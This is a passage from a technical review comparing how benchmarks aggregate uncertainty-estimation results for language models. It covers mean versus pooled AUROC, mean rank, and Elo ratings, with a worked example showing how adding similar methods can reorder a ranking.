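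Benchmarks also differ in which answer they score. Ye and colleagues use the greedy answer, while Ielanskyi and colleagues use beam search, which in their setup keeps the ten most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one. Each study used only one type of decoding, so neither can show how much this choice affects the ranking of the uncertainty methods.

Researchers must also decide which data to leave out. Ye and colleagues excluded outputs that Python could not parse, since a call that never runs does no damage. These made up 3.4% of outputs on average but about 17% for Gemma 3 4B. Counting them as errors gave a similar ranking of methods (rank correlation 0.94). Ielanskyi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, at their reviewers' request but left it out of their summary. They argued, reasonably, that it's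 unclear what kind of uncertainty its correctness labels reflect, but excluding it still changes what the average covers.

### Averaging and pooling

With results from several tasks, researchers can average the AUROCs or pool all the answers and compute a single AUROC. The section on AUROC warned that pooling rewards a method for recognizing the harder dataset. Ye and colleagues make the opposite case: a deployed system usually has one threshold for every kind of request, so its designers need to know how well scores compare across tasks. The choice changes the results for their four answerable tasks:

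| Method | Mean of four AUROCs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, identical texts grouped | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Length | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Perplexity nearly matches sequence probability within tasks but is clearly worse when all tasks share a threshold. Length improves the most under a shared threshold, probably because requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more errors. The two columns measure different things, and both are useful.

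A mean of AUROCs preserves the size of each gap, so one large failure can outweigh several narrow wins. It also gives noisy tasks the same weight as precise ones. For sequence probability on Qwen3-1.7B, Ou and colleagues report errors of 0.007 on TriviaQA, 0.050 on GSM8K and 0.045 on HumanEval. The mean of the three AUROCs has an error of about 0.023, nearly all of it from GSM8K and HumanEval. Weighting the tasks by their precision would reduce this error, but TriviaQA would get 96% of the weight.

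Mean rank gives each task equal influence, however widely its AUROCs are spread. But a tiny difference in AUROC can affect rank as much as a large one. On GSM8K, the AUROCs of five agreement scores for Qwen3-1.7B are within 0.006 of one another, yet the scores take up five consecutive ranks, as many as a gap of 0.20 might span on another task.

Averaging over metrics also adds a hidden weight. Ou and colleagues combine seven metrics into an overall ranking, which DegMat and EigV lead. Two of the seven, AURC and AUARC, are based on the same curve turned upside down, so that curve counts twice in the ranking.

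### When another method changes the order

Mean rank has a further problem, because the order of two methods can depend on which others are in the benchmark. Suppose methods X, Y and Z have these AUROCs on three tasks, and Z′ is a slightly worse copy of Z:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Y | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
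| Z′ | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The mean ranks of X and Y depend on the company they keep:

| Methods in the benchmark | Mean rank of X | Mean rank of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| X, Y, Z and Z′ | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Adding Z ties X with Y, and adding a copy of Z puts Y ahead, even though no result for X or Y has changed. One extra method can at most produce a tie over three tasks, but it can reverse the order over five if X wins three, Y wins two, and the new method falls between them only on the two that Y wins.

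This could easily happen in practice, because benchmarks contain many variants of the same idea. If a benchmark includes five versions of a graph score, any task where those versions do moderately well counts for more when comparing two other methods.

Mean AUROC does not have this problem, since Y is ahead whichever other methods are compared. The share of direct wins does not have it either, but by that measure X is ahead, because it beats Y on two tasks out of three. However, direct wins can form a cycle in which one method beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

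### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose combining results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They treat each combination of dataset and model as a game that the method with the higher AUROC wins. If X and Y have ratings R_X and R_Y, the expected result for X is

E_X = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_Y − R_X)/400))

After the game, X's rating changes by K(S_X − E_X), where S_X is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E_X is X's expected result. Y's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. All methods start at 1,000, and K is 2, so the winner of the first game gains one point. A favorite that leads by 400 points has an expected result of 0.91, so it gains only 0.18 points for a win and loses 1.82 for a defeat. The program picks a random combination and two random methods, updates their ratings, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each method's final rating is its average rating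 over the last 1,000 steps.

Elo ratings have the same problem as mean rank. They settle when each method's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of methods is compared equally often, a higher share of wins means a higher rating. That share is equivalent to mean rank, because a method's rank on a task depends only on how many others it beats. In the example, X would settle about 120 points above Y if they were the only two methods. Adding Z would make their ratings equal, and adding Z′ as well would put Y about 77 points ahead. The ratings would then imply a 61% chance that Y beats X, although Y wins only one in three of their comparisons.

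The ratings of Ielanskyi and colleagues differ considerably between parts of their test suite:

- On code, Eigenscore and sequence probability did well, which they link to the longer outputs.
- On perturbation detection, uncertainty should rise as more of the words in a passage are shuffled. Dividing by length helped both sequence probability and semantic entropy here, and the length of the answer was itself a very strong score.
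- On nearly everything else, dividing by length was harmful, according to the paper. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning also usually made the scores worse.
- With models that had no instruction tuning, a random control score received a high rating, which means that the real methods often lost to it.
- With instruction-tuned models, perplexity was above the average of 1,000, but there was no single task for which it was the obvious choice.
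- P(True) did not stand out on any task.

They conclude that no method suits all tasks, which fits the weak agreement between datasets in the previous section. The finding about length is less certain, because in the same paper length-normalized semantic entropy placed in the top three on question answering far more often than the ordinary version. The two summaries needn't conflict, since a method can often rank near the top and rank low the rest of the time, but they would lead a reader to choose different methods.

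The 100,000 Elo updates replay a few dozen results, so the ratings can become very stable without becoming more certain. Their variation over the last 1,000 steps reflects the random order of the games. Resampling the questions or the models would be a better test of the ratings. The ratings also still depend on how the tasks are weighted. The suite has nine combinations for constrained writing and five for code, so random draws give constrained writing almost twice as much influence as code.

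Unlike mean rank, Elo can compare methods tested on only partly overlapping tasks. But this assumes that a method's strength carries over from one task to another. If no method suits all tasks, a method's rating on trivia questions is a poor substitute for testing it on code.
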